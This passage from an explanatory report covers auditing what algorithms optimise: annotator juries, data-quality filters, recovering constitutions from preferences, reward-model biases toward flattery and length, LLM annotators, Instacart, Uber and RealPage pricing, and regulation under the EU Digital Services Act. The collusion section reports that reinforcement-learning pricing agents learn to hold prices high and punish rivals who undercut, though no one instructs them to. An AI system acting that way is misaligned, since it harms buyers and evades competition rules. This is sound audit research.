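The researchers then had moderators from Discord and Reddit choose juries. In the 16 usable responses, moderators gave non-white jurors 2.9 times their share of the original labels. An average of 13.6% of decisions changed between "toxic" and "not toxic". Random pairs of annotators had disagreed 46.4% of the time on the comments that flipped and 37.2% of the time on the rest. Some of the changes may have come from the new model rather than the juries, because the researchers compared the juries' decisions with those of a standard classifier. Running the new model with the dataset's original mix of annotators would have separated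 the two effects.

The jurors are also simulations of real annotators, who were never asked about the new comments. A moderator can pick a prejudiced jury as easily as a fair one. Gordon and colleagues add that a platform could use its jury to avoid blame for its policy, and they recommend that platforms publish the jury's composition.

### Labels that no annotator assigned

Developers of language models usually filter text from the web before training on it. OpenAI filtered text for GPT-3, its 2020 model, with a classifier that had learned to tell books, Wikipedia and popular web pages from a random sample of the web. Text that resembled the first group counted as high quality. People's decisions had shaped that group, although no annotator had judged the text in it. The popular pages, for example, came from links in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, when 71% of Reddit's users were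 men.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt such a filter from OpenAI's description to find out whose writing it scores highly. They applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. Each effect was modest. Average scores rose by about one percentage point for each doubling of local home values, and by about the same amount for each 14-point increase in the urban share of the county's population. Together, school and area characteristics explained 14% of the variation in scores between newspapers.

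Subject matter had a larger effect. Among opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election would score about 35 points higher than one about food. A filter could therefore remove a lot of ordinary local writing without anyone deciding it was bad.

The filter did not measure quality in a broader sense that might have justified these gaps. It gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. On essays from an English proficiency exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did. The filter had learned to score text by its resemblance to a reference collection, a proxy with the same weakness as medical spending in the care-management case. The study measured scores, so its results don't show how much text from rural schools OpenAI's filter discarded.

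### Recovering the standard behind preferences

Chatbot developers often show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use the choices to train a reward model, which learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The data include which answer each person chose but rarely their reason for choosing it.

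In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, for a language model to apply when it judges answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from the choices to the principles:

1. A language model sees pairs of answers with the human choice, and suggests principles that might explain it.
2. Software groups suggestions that mean nearly the same thing.
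3. It keeps one from each group.
4. The language model decides which answer each principle favours in each pair, and the software counts how often that matches the human choice.
5. The best-performing principles form the constitution.

To test the constitution, the researchers have a language model use it to choose between answers, then compare the model's choices with people's. A model whose choices already tend to match people's could do well without using the constitution, so Findeis and colleagues reversed every human choice in one dataset. The model matched 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one derived from 65 comparisons, so the constitution clearly affected its choices.

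The method also found preferences that no sensible guideline would include. On Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on chatbots' answers, choosing the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1% of the votes to which it applied. Voters may like thorough answers, which tend to be long, rather than padding itself. Findeis and colleagues stress that their principles are correlated with the choices but may not have caused them, and that several constitutions can fit the same data.

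A list of principles also doesn't fully explain a judge's choices, because it doesn't settle conflicts between the principles. If the principles are to give concrete steps, be brief and be polite, one answer might give concrete steps while another is brief and polite. Counting principles favours the second answer, but a judge who cares most about concrete steps will pick the first.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using the same principles to choose between answers: asking a language model to judge, and counting which answer more principles favoured. The two methods agreed on 73.4% of comparisons. The language model matched 64.5% of the human choices and the count matched 60.7%, though some of the language model's lead may have come from its own preferences where the principles left gaps. After the researchers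 refined the principles, the scores were nearly level, at 65.5% and 64.6%, but the two methods still disagreed on more than a fifth of comparisons.

Different language models also apply the same principle differently. When two models both marked a principle as relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time. The same model, run twice, gave the same result 80.5% of the time, so much of the disagreement was inconsistency within each model. An auditor who reports a recovered constitution should therefore name the model used to interpret it. The list also leaves a third of human choices unexplained, so nobody should present it as the rule that annotators followed.

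In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) turned each answer in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They trained a small neural network to describe each difference using about four of 32 features, and had a language model put the features into words. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

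| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Developers often mix such datasets. A developer that combined the first and the third would teach its model both that refusing is bad and that it is sometimes right. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in LMArena, a model's safety score improved by 37% with no loss of general performance.

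They also separate what people prefer from what a dataset can reveal about their preferences. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, no analysis can show whether annotators prefer religious ones. Annotators for two of the datasets received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. In one dataset, the answers differed mainly in style and in whether the chatbot engaged with the question, while in the other they differed in content. Whoever generated the answers therefore limited which judgements the annotators could express.

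To check the features, the researchers compared them with reasons that some annotators had written. At least one active feature matched the reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers because their numerical representations probably don't capture correctness. An auditor therefore can't use this method to find out whether annotators favour correct answers.

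### Judgements that come with the base model

Even a perfect account of the annotators' preferences would not fully describe a reward model. Developers usually build one by further training an existing language model, and some of the original model's leanings remain.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom". Across ten reward models and 54 prompts, those based on Llama favoured words about achievement and independence, while those based on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The researchers found the same difference in the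 original language models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. A developer who chooses Llama over Gemma therefore appears to be choosing some values that no annotator supplied. The size of the effect on a working chatbot is uncertain, because one-word answers are far from normal use.

An auditor can query a reward model repeatedly without the fatigue or memory of earlier answers that could affect a human rater. Changing one feature of an answer and checking whether the score moves tests whether that feature affects the score or is only correlated with it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used altered answers to filter possible explanations of one reward model's scores. Six suspect mechanisms remained, including higher scores for redundant elaboration and for prestigious-sounding language. Training against such cues made three reward models more robust to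 them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence.

### Language models as annotators

Companies increasingly use language models to label data. The labels then combine the judgement of the people who wrote the model's training text, the developer who adjusted its behaviour, and whoever wrote the prompt. X withholds the prompts and definitions behind Grok's labels, so outsiders can't examine even the prompt writer's judgement.

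The best argument for labelling data with language models is that their labels seem to differ from people's in the same cases where people disagree with each other. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 language models, three human coders and a group of crowd workers classified the same texts using the same written rules. Agreement between the models and the human coders was higher on tasks where the coders agreed more with each other, and the models' labels differed from the coders' on the same texts that the coders labelled differently. A mismatch between a model and one human is therefore weak evidence that the model is wrong.

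However, all three coders were PhD students with training in political science, so their agreement with a model doesn't show that it can stand in for people with different backgrounds. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that on contested tasks such as hate speech, language models tend to agree with each other more than people do and may hide a useful diversity of views. Models still disagree on some labels, though. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of examples in a safety dataset, so a developer who swaps one model for another may change thousands of labels.

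An auditor might test whether a model can replace human annotators by leaving out each person in turn and checking whether the model agrees with the others at least as well as that person did. This test can fail badly. Suppose the model always sides with group A, the majority on the comment that split five annotators three to two. If someone from group A is left out, the other four split evenly, so the model and the person each agree with two of them. If someone from group B is left out, the model agrees with three of the other four, while the person agrees with one. The model does at least as well as every human. The company could use this result to justify replacing all five, and group B's view would be lost before any vote took place.

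A better test reports agreement separately for each group and compares the spread of the model's answers with the spread of people's. The auditor can also rewrite harmless comments in another dialect, reword the prompt, or switch models, and count how many labels change. Asking one model to play several kinds of annotator is a doubtful shortcut. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the research, calls this approach methodologically limited and says that language models' judgements understate how much people disagree.

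### Is disagreement an error?

Majority voting treats a dissenting label as a mistake, and often it is one. If four people see a bicycle in a photograph and the fifth doesn't, the fifth probably clicked the wrong button. Giving dissenters more seats on the jury is also the wrong remedy when a question has a factual answer. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which three professional fact-checkers all agreed on only half of the web pages they assessed. They needed more evidence to settle the other half.

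Toxicity is different, because part of the question is whom a comment hurts and how much that matters. An auditor can estimate how much of the disagreement is carelessness by having the same people label the same comments again later. Say that two annotators disagree on 30% of comments, and that each contradicts their own earlier answer 10% of the time (invented figures). If the slips are random, two people with the same view of a comment will disagree 10% of the time, and two people with opposite views 90% of the time. With d as the share of comments on which their views really differ,

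0.9d + 0.1(1 − d) = 0.3

so d is 0.25. Carelessness explains only a small part of this disagreement, and a majority vote would mostly be deleting opinions.

Some of those opinions may be about the wording of the guideline. The auditor can clarify the definition, have people label the comments again, and see how far d falls. If it does fall, the new wording may have cleared up a misunderstanding, or it may have led annotators to take one side. For example, if an early draft used "offensive" and the final one uses "offensive to most readers", the two annotators from group B might now answer "no" to the first comment without having changed their minds. All five votes would then match, and even a complete record of them would not show the disagreement. The auditor would need the earlier draft and the labels people gave under it.

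## How can an auditor tell what a pricing algorithm is trying to do?

Pricing algorithms seldom need annotators, because sellers can judge a price by the sales it produces. The objective is also easier to guess than a news feed's, since most sellers want profit, but an auditor who sees only prices can't confirm that guess. Suppose a shop sells 100 − 10p units a day at a price of £p, and each unit costs it £4. Its profit is highest at £7 and its revenue at £5. A price of £5 could therefore come from this shop maximising revenue, perhaps to win customers from a rival, or from a shop with the same demand but no cost per unit, such as a seller of downloads, maximising profit.

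Buyers often care more about what information the seller used. If someone pays £5 for an item that a neighbour bought for £4, any of four pricing practices may have caused the difference.

| Practice | What determines the price | What an auditor should see |
|---|---|---|
| Demand-based (dynamic) pricing | Stock, time of day, how many people are buying | Everyone gets the same price at the same moment, but it changes over time |
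| Random price test | A lottery run by the seller | People get different prices at the same moment, and nothing about them predicts who gets which |
| Individual pricing | Data about the shopper | People get different prices at the same moment, and changing a shopper's data changes the price |
| Coordinated pricing | Rivals' private data, or how rivals would react to a price cut | Each seller may treat all shoppers alike, so the evidence lies in how sellers respond to each other |

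### Same item, same moment

An auditor can distinguish between demand-based pricing, random tests and individual pricing by having many people request the same item at the same moment. Each person should also send a duplicate request from the same account. The time between a person's two requests should match the time between different people's requests. The duplicates measure background noise, such as pages that load an old price.

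In an invented example, 50 of 100 people see £4 and the other 50 see £5. The duplicates differ for only two people, while two people picked at random see different prices about half the time. Noise and changing demand therefore explain very little of the variation, so the seller is sorting people somehow.

The auditor then checks whether any trait predicts the price. Say that half the participants are regular customers, and that 32 of the 50 regulars saw £5, compared with 18 of the 50 newcomers. A lottery would produce a gap that large less than one time in 100. If the figures had been 27 and 23, a lottery would produce at least that gap about half the time, and the auditor would have no evidence of individual pricing. (An auditor who checks twenty traits should expect one of them to look suspicious at the usual 1-in-20 threshold by luck alone.)

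Even the larger gap doesn't show that the seller uses purchase history, since regulars may also live closer to the shop or own older phones. The auditor can test this by setting up matched accounts that differ only in purchase history, as in sock-puppet audits of feeds.

### Instacart's price tests

In 2022 Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform, bought Eversight, a company whose software runs price experiments. In September 2025 the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the testing organisation Consumer Reports and the journalism non-profit More Perfect Union investigated the prices Instacart shoppers were seeing. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), published that December, describes five tests. In four of them, volunteers joined a video call, opened the same store on Instacart, put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts and took screenshots of the prices.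 In the fifth, they did this together in a conference room. Of 437 participants, 193 sent in usable records.

Shoppers saw more than one price for 74% of the items. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. One Safeway in Washington, D.C. had five prices for a dozen eggs, from $3.99 to $4.79. Totals for the same basket varied by about 7%.

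Demand-based pricing can't explain five prices for the same item at the same time. The conference-room test gave the same results as the others, so distance between shoppers wasn't the cause either. Stray loading errors are also unlikely, because most shoppers fell into groups whose members saw identical prices for every item, though the investigators don't describe any duplicate requests. Age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart did not predict who paid more, but the investigators had no shopping history for the Safeway tests. With 193 people spread over five tests, they could also have missed a small effect.

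Instacart told the investigators that it assigned customers to price groups at random, by product category and location, without using personal or demographic data. It also said that the tests were "not dynamic pricing" because prices never changed in real time, according to CBS (2025). The findings are consistent with both statements. However, Instacart added that brands advertising on the platform may use data on people's behaviour to decide on discounts. A company could therefore give everyone the same list price and still set individual prices through discounts.

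The investigators estimated that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, which is 7% of Instacart's own figure for annual spending. This is too high for a typical household. The 7% is roughly the gap between the most expensive and cheapest baskets, so a household would lose that much only if it was always in the most expensive group and would otherwise have been in the cheapest. To work out the real cost, the investigators would have needed to know prices before the test began. At a Safeway in Seattle, for example, 8% of shoppers saw Wheat Thins crackers at $3.99, 8% at $4.31, 22% at $4.69 and 62% at $4.89, for an average of $4.73. If the normal price was $4.89, as Instacart's claim that most customers see the standard price implies, the test saved shoppers 16 cents on average. If it was $3.99, the test cost them 74 cents.

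It was also unclear who had chosen to run some of the tests. Instacart said retailers set and control their prices on its platform, but Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added its own charge and had been testing the size of that charge. On 22 December Instacart said it was ending the programme, as reported in the Associated Press's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

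A random test measures demand but does not show what the retailer is trying to achieve. Instacart's chief executive told investors in 2024 that its pricing tools helped to identify the product categories in which customers were more sensitive to price. A retailer could use that knowledge to cut prices where shoppers are sensitive, raise them where they are not, or do both. Instacart advertised increases of 1% to 3% in a store's sales and 2% to 5% in "incremental margins", which suggests that it expected retailers to use the results to raise profit. An auditor would have to follow prices after a test ended to confirm that.

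### Prices set from personal data

Shoppers' screenshots show what a company charged, but not what its software could do. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered eight companies to provide information about services that enable surveillance pricing, which means using data about a person to set that person's price. These intermediaries were able to set different prices based on detailed data about individuals, according to Groundwork Collaborative's summary of the preliminary 2025 report. This finding doesn't establish how many shops used the capability, or whether their customers paid more as a result. Groundwork Collaborative also reports that the Trump administration had shelved the investigation by December 2025.

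New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires businesses, with some exemptions, to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" wherever that is true. The law firm Clark Hill notes that the act defines personal data broadly, as anything that could reasonably be linked to a person or device. Businesses don't need to display the notice for a random price test that ignores such data, or for a price that rises for everyone when stock runs low.

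The notice does not say which data the seller used or whether using that data raised the price. Groundwork Collaborative doubts that it will help shoppers much, but thinks it could point researchers to companies worth examining. A missing notice may be more useful, because if a seller displays none and an auditor finds that changing the history of matched accounts changes the price, the auditor has evidence of a possible breach.

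The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued, arguing that the required sentence violated its members' freedom of speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025, as Stempel reported for Reuters. The federation appealed, and the New York Attorney General defended the law in *Brief for Appellee* (February 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, supported the state and reported that legislatures across the country were considering laws of their own (EPIC, 2026).

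### Uber's two prices

Uber sets both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay for every trip. In Britain it used to keep a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it began introducing dynamic pricing, starting in London. Fare and pay now vary independently, depending on place, time, the chance of a cancellation and factors that Uber does not disclose. Drivers can't see the fare in the app, and Uber bars them from asking passengers.

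For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) obtained trip data through data protection law, which lets people in the UK demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. A non-profit called Worker Info Exchange made requests for 258 drivers, and the Oxford researchers assembled the replies into records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The replies lacked trip numbers, so the team had to match fares to payments by their timestamps. For a year, from February 2022 until dynamic pricing arrived, the fare field no longer contained what the passenger had paid.

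Uber had said that its share remained stable on average, and the mean was still 25%, but the median rose to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It tended to keep a larger share of higher fares, so an average that counts every trip equally can understate its share of total fares. For example, if Uber kept 0%, 25% and 50% of fares of £10, £20 and £40, its average share would be 25%, but it would keep £25 of the £70, or 36%. In the real data, the amount left for Uber after paying the driver rose from £8.47 per hour of driving in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24.

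How much drivers' hourly pay fell depends on whether waiting for a job counts as work. Average pay before expenses, counting waiting time as an employment tribunal did, fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation. By Uber's definition, which leaves out waiting, it fell from £37.01 to £35.91. Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards.

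The researchers attribute the new spread in Uber's share directly to dynamic pricing. They do not attribute the fall in pay directly to it, because the number of drivers, passenger demand and traffic may have changed too. The volunteers may also have been unhappier with Uber than most of its 100,000 or so British drivers.

Binns and colleagues also tested whether earlier trips could still predict a trip's pay after dynamic pricing was introduced. They trained models on one year's trips and tested them on the next year's, using a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Models trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022. Those trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, far worse than guessing the average, so the old relationships between a trip and its pay no longer held. Models trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, which shows that pay still followed a pattern, but drivers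 would not have learned it from their years of experience before dynamic pricing.

None of these records contains Uber's objective. A company trying to maximise its own margin would keep more of the high fares, but a company that subsidised cheap trips to keep drivers available, and recovered the money on expensive ones, could produce the same pattern. To tell these goals apart, an auditor would need to know what Uber's software predicts about drivers and passengers before it sets the two prices.

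*FairFare* (2025), an American project, avoids the averaging problem by comparing average fees with average fares. Across 76,625 rides from 45 drivers, the average fee was $7.44 and the average fare was $24.71, so fees were 30% of fares.

### How software can learn not to compete

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed in simulations that two pricing algorithms can reach coordinated high prices without making a deal or communicating, even when their only instruction is to maximise their own profit.

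They used Q-learning, a simple method of trial and error. Each algorithm keeps a table with a row for every combination of prices that the sellers might have charged last time and a column for every price it could charge next. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from that choice. The algorithm usually picks the price with the highest estimate and occasionally picks one at random. It then updates the cell it used:

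new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α sets how fast the algorithm learns and δ how much it values future profit. Suppose that α is 0.1, δ is 0.9, and the estimates for keeping a high price and for undercutting the rival both start at 100 (invented figures). Keeping the price high earns 12 now and leads to a situation worth 100, so its estimate becomes 90 + 0.1 × (12 + 90) = 100.2. Undercutting earns 18 now, but the rival responds with low prices, which leads to a situation worth only 85, so the estimate for undercutting becomes 90 + 0.1 × (18 + 76.5) = 99.45. The algorithm has begun to favour keeping the price high, even though undercutting earned more immediately.

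In the simulations, prices settled somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. If one seller cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices. The effect was weaker with three or four sellers but still substantial.

Calvano and colleagues argue that high prices alone do not prove collusion. Earlier simulations had produced high prices even with algorithms that had no memory. Those algorithms couldn't have punished a rival for cutting its price, and had presumably just failed to find the best price. An auditor with copies of the software can test for punishment by forcing one seller to cut its price for a single round and seeing how the other responds.

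Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, extend this idea to every possible combination of past prices. They stop the algorithms from learning, work out what each would charge after each combination, and draw an arrow from that combination to the one that follows. Two features of the resulting map correlated strongly with a standard profit-based measure of collusion: the number of arrows leading straight into the combination where prices settle, and the degree to which routes across the map run through a single point. The auditor needs access to every seller's algorithm, but not to sales or cost data.

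### Does this happen in real markets?

The main objection to the simulations is that the algorithms took too long to settle. They needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, as Calvano and colleagues acknowledged, and a million rounds would take about 114 years if prices changed once an hour.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tests a newer kind of algorithm, which learns about nearby prices from each result instead of updating one table entry at a time. It could reach high prices within about 50,000 rounds, or just under six years of hourly price changes. In 36% of cases, the algorithms learned punishments that made undercutting unprofitable. The market was still very simple, with two identical sellers, constant demand and costs, and no new competitors. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), where sellers change their prices at different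 times, collusion depends strongly on what information the algorithms use to set prices. An auditor should therefore ask for the list of inputs early.

Some researchers doubt that the original algorithms learned to collude. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, cite one group that re-examined the simulations and found insufficient evidence that such algorithms systematically learn collusive strategies. They cite another group that traced seemingly collusive prices to poor exploration by the algorithms.

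The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought pricing software, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available in 2017. In an earlier version of the study, Assad reported that where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. If the software had only been better at finding profitable prices, a station that adopted it alone should have gained something.

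According to Frick, the margins rose gradually over a couple of years, as they would if the algorithms were learning. But two years of hourly prices is about 17,500 rounds, roughly a third of what even Frick's algorithms needed. Perhaps the real software had been trained on simulated markets, or worked in some other way. Competing stations may also have bought it from the same supplier. An auditor can't tell from prices and margins alone which of these explanations is right.

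### Testing for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose an audit that needs neither the code nor proof that sellers communicated. It relies on the fact that colluding sellers pass up short-term profit to avoid a price war. If a rival is charging £10, for example, a seller could often earn more today by charging £9, and a competitive seller would do so.

Regret measures how much money the seller passed up. Take any rule that replaces each price the seller charged with another, such as "whenever you charged £10, charge £9". The regret for that rule is the extra profit per round that it would have earned, with rivals' prices left as they were:

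regret = (1/T) Σ [(p′ₜ − c) × xₜ(p′ₜ) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)]

T is the number of rounds, pₜ the price charged in round t, p′ₜ the price the rule would replace it with, xₜ(p) the number of units the seller would have sold at price p, and c the cost of a unit. Calibrated regret is the regret for the rule that would have earned the most. Learning takes time, so the audit allows some regret at first, but the average should shrink towards zero.

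In an invented example, a shop sells a product that costs it £4 a unit. The shop charges £7 on quiet days and £10 on busy days, and the two kinds of day are equally common.

| | Sales at £7 | Sales at £9 | Sales at £10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 40 | 5 | 2 |
| Busy day | 90 | 66 | 50 |

The shop earns £120 on a quiet day and £300 on a busy one, an average of £210. If it had charged £9 whenever it charged £10, it would have earned £330 on busy days and averaged £225. Its calibrated regret is the difference, £15 a day.

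A weaker test compares the shop only with the best single price. Charging £7 every day would have earned an average of £195, and the shop made more than that, so the shop would pass. Its profit from knowing which days are busy hides the missing £15. Calibrated regret avoids this problem. It allows the shop to charge more on busy days, but once the shop's prices show that it can recognise a busy day, the shop must choose a good price for one.

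In practice the auditor doesn't know what the shop would have sold at £9. Under the 2024 proposal, sellers try every price occasionally and log the probability of each. The auditor then divides the results by those probabilities, as engineers do to correct for exposure in a ranking log. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement to try every price. For prices that the seller avoided, the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the data. If the shop never charged £9 on a busy day, its sales at that price could have been anything up to the 90 it makes at £7. The auditor would assume 90, which raises the regret to £75. The shop would then have a good reason to try £9 occasionally.

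### What a pass proves

A seller that passes has set prices close to the most profitable ones, given what its rivals charged, for at least one cost the auditor considers plausible. This reliance on an assumed cost is a serious weakness. If the shop's product cost £6 a unit, £10 would be its best busy-day price, earning £200 against £198 at £9, and £7 would still be best on quiet days. An auditor who accepts any cost up to £6 would therefore find no regret and pass the shop, while one who knows the cost is at most £5 would still find regret of £7 a day. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same problem in simulations, where Q-learning sellers with high prices passed once the auditor allowed for costs far above the real ones. They recommend investigating what costs are reasonable in the industry.

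A pass also applies only to one stretch of trading. The same algorithm might collude with a different rival next year. A pass also doesn't prove that buyers got competitive prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that if one seller uses an algorithm with no calibrated regret, a second seller can raise prices for both by committing to a fixed pattern of prices, without making threats. A regulator that tested only the first seller would miss this, so it would have to test every seller in the market.

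A seller that fails the test may be colluding, or it may just be bad at pricing. Hartline, Long and Zhang accept this but argue that regulators could still require sellers to pass, because methods that achieve low regret already exist and sellers can adapt any good algorithm to collect the necessary data. This would be a new rule, since current American law generally allows sellers to keep prices high by watching each other if they have no agreement to do so.

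### RealPage and the pooled rents

The US Justice Department sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents, in August 2024. It could bring the case because landlords had signed contracts with RealPage and supplied it with data. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out its allegations and the settlement.

RealPage's AIRM and YieldStar products drew on confidential records from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and occupancy forecasts. The government alleged that RealPage and the landlords had agreed to share this information and to use software that they knew would align their rents. The statement does not identify an objective function that maximised the landlords' joint profit. Much of the case concerned rules, called guardrails, that overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents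 above the competitive level.

One of these rules set a hard floor and a soft ceiling, both calculated from competitors' data. The software could recommend rents above the ceiling but not below the floor. Suppose the floor is $1,800 and the ceiling is $2,200. If the model initially recommends $1,700 for half of a landlord's flats and $2,300 for the rest, the rule raises the $1,700 to $1,800 but leaves the $2,300 unchanged, so the average rises from $2,000 to $2,050. An auditor who examined only the model's forecasts would find no bias in them, because the rule causes the increase.

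The settlement, which the two sides proposed on 24 November 2025 and which needed a judge's approval, changed both the data and the rules:

- When it recommends a rent, the software may not use competing landlords' private data, apart from limited exceptions such as borrowed records from a different metropolitan area.
- RealPage may train its models on private data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state.
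- Rents may fall below the floor by the same percentage as they may exceed the ceiling, and each landlord sets that percentage.
- RealPage may not reward or require acceptance of its recommendations, conduct market surveys of private data, or host discussions of pricing strategy among landlords.
- A monitor checks compliance for three years, and the government may inspect the software's code.

With a limit of 5% in the example above, the lowest rent would be $1,710 and the average $2,005, so most of the upward push would disappear.

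Gail Slater, the official in charge of antitrust, called the settlement "as good as any relief we would get", according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025). Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, a campaign group, called the settlement a sham in Common Dreams, arguing that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing.

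An inspector with access to the software could check compliance with the ban on private data by changing only a competitor's confidential occupancy figures and seeing whether the recommended rent changes. That test would not answer Hepner's objection, because if many landlords give the same public rents to the same model, their recommended rents can still rise together without any confidential data. An auditor could look for that with a regret test on each landlord's rents, but would first need a good estimate of what it costs to let a flat.

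## What can the law make a company disclose?

The US government negotiated a right to inspect RealPage's code only after a lawsuit. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to disclose information before anyone has proved wrongdoing. The heaviest duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, counts about 25 of these, including ChatGPT, which was added recently.

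None of the duties makes a company state outright what its system maximises, but several come close.

| Duty | Who gets the information | What it can reveal about the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the main ranking parameters in plain language (Article 27) | Everyone | Which signals matter most, but not their weights |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | Regulators, and later the public | Which side effects the company knows about |
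| Pay for a yearly independent audit (Article 37) | Regulators, and later the public | Whether an outside firm accepts the company's account |
| Offer a feed without profiling (Article 38) | Every user | A baseline for the personalised feed |
| Explain the system's design and logic on request (Article 40(3)) | Regulators | Possibly the whole value model and the reasons for it |
| Give data to vetted researchers (Article 40(4)) | Approved researchers | Possibly logs and test results |

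The plain-language duty leaves a lot undisclosed. Suppose a platform truthfully states that a reply counts for more than a repost and a repost for more than a like. That statement is true if the weights are 5, 1 and 0.5, in which case the parking argument from the earlier example scores 0.10 and the recipe 0.08, leaving copied links aside. It is also true if the reply weight is 2 and the other weights are unchanged, but then the recipe ranks higher, with 0.068 to the parking argument's 0.055.

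A feed without profiling doesn't use data about the user to personalise the results. Auditors can compare it with the normal feed, but Article 38 doesn't specify how the platform should rank it. If both feeds favour videos that hold people's attention, the comparison will show the effect of the personal data but not the goal that the feeds share.

The DSA requires companies to consider the design of their recommender systems when they assess risks to, for example, elections, public health and children. These assessments are useful partly because they are dated, so a company that has described a side effect in one can't later call it unforeseen.

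Platforms choose and pay the auditors who check these documents. In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) warned that without a set method, audits could become "audit-washing", a way for platforms to legitimise what they were already doing. To prevent this, Meßmer and Degeling proposed breaking each broad risk into testable scenarios that name the person affected, the harm and the part of the platform involved. For example, "harm to mental well-being" might become "the main feed shows a young adult in a crisis too much content about self-harm".

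Auditors are sometimes independent enough to disagree with their clients. In 2026, Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The two ratings did not lead Pornhub to change its product.

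### Can anyone get the source code and weights?

Regulators probably can. Besides the right to an explanation, Article 72 lets the European Commission order access to a platform's databases and algorithms.

It is less clear what companies must disclose to researchers. Bekavac and Mayer note that Article 40(4) neither names source code nor excludes it. The Commission's detailed rules, in effect since October 2025, give examples of what researchers may request, including data used to personalise recommendations and the results of A/B tests. Those results could be more useful than the code, because a researcher who also had a record of which changes the company launched could use them to estimate how much weight managers give to user satisfaction.

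However, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that researchers must be studying systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. General curiosity about a company's goals isn't enough. A request for ranking weights would therefore have to explain why, say, a study of teenagers' exposure to dieting videos needs them. The platform may ask the regulator to amend the request on the grounds that sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but must propose an alternative.

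The platform could also argue that a ranking weight isn't "data". The DSA doesn't define the word, and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies exploit this by interpreting "data" to mean aggregated, anonymised, predefined datasets. That reading covers a table of average viewing times, but not a weight, a launch memo or an instruction to annotators.

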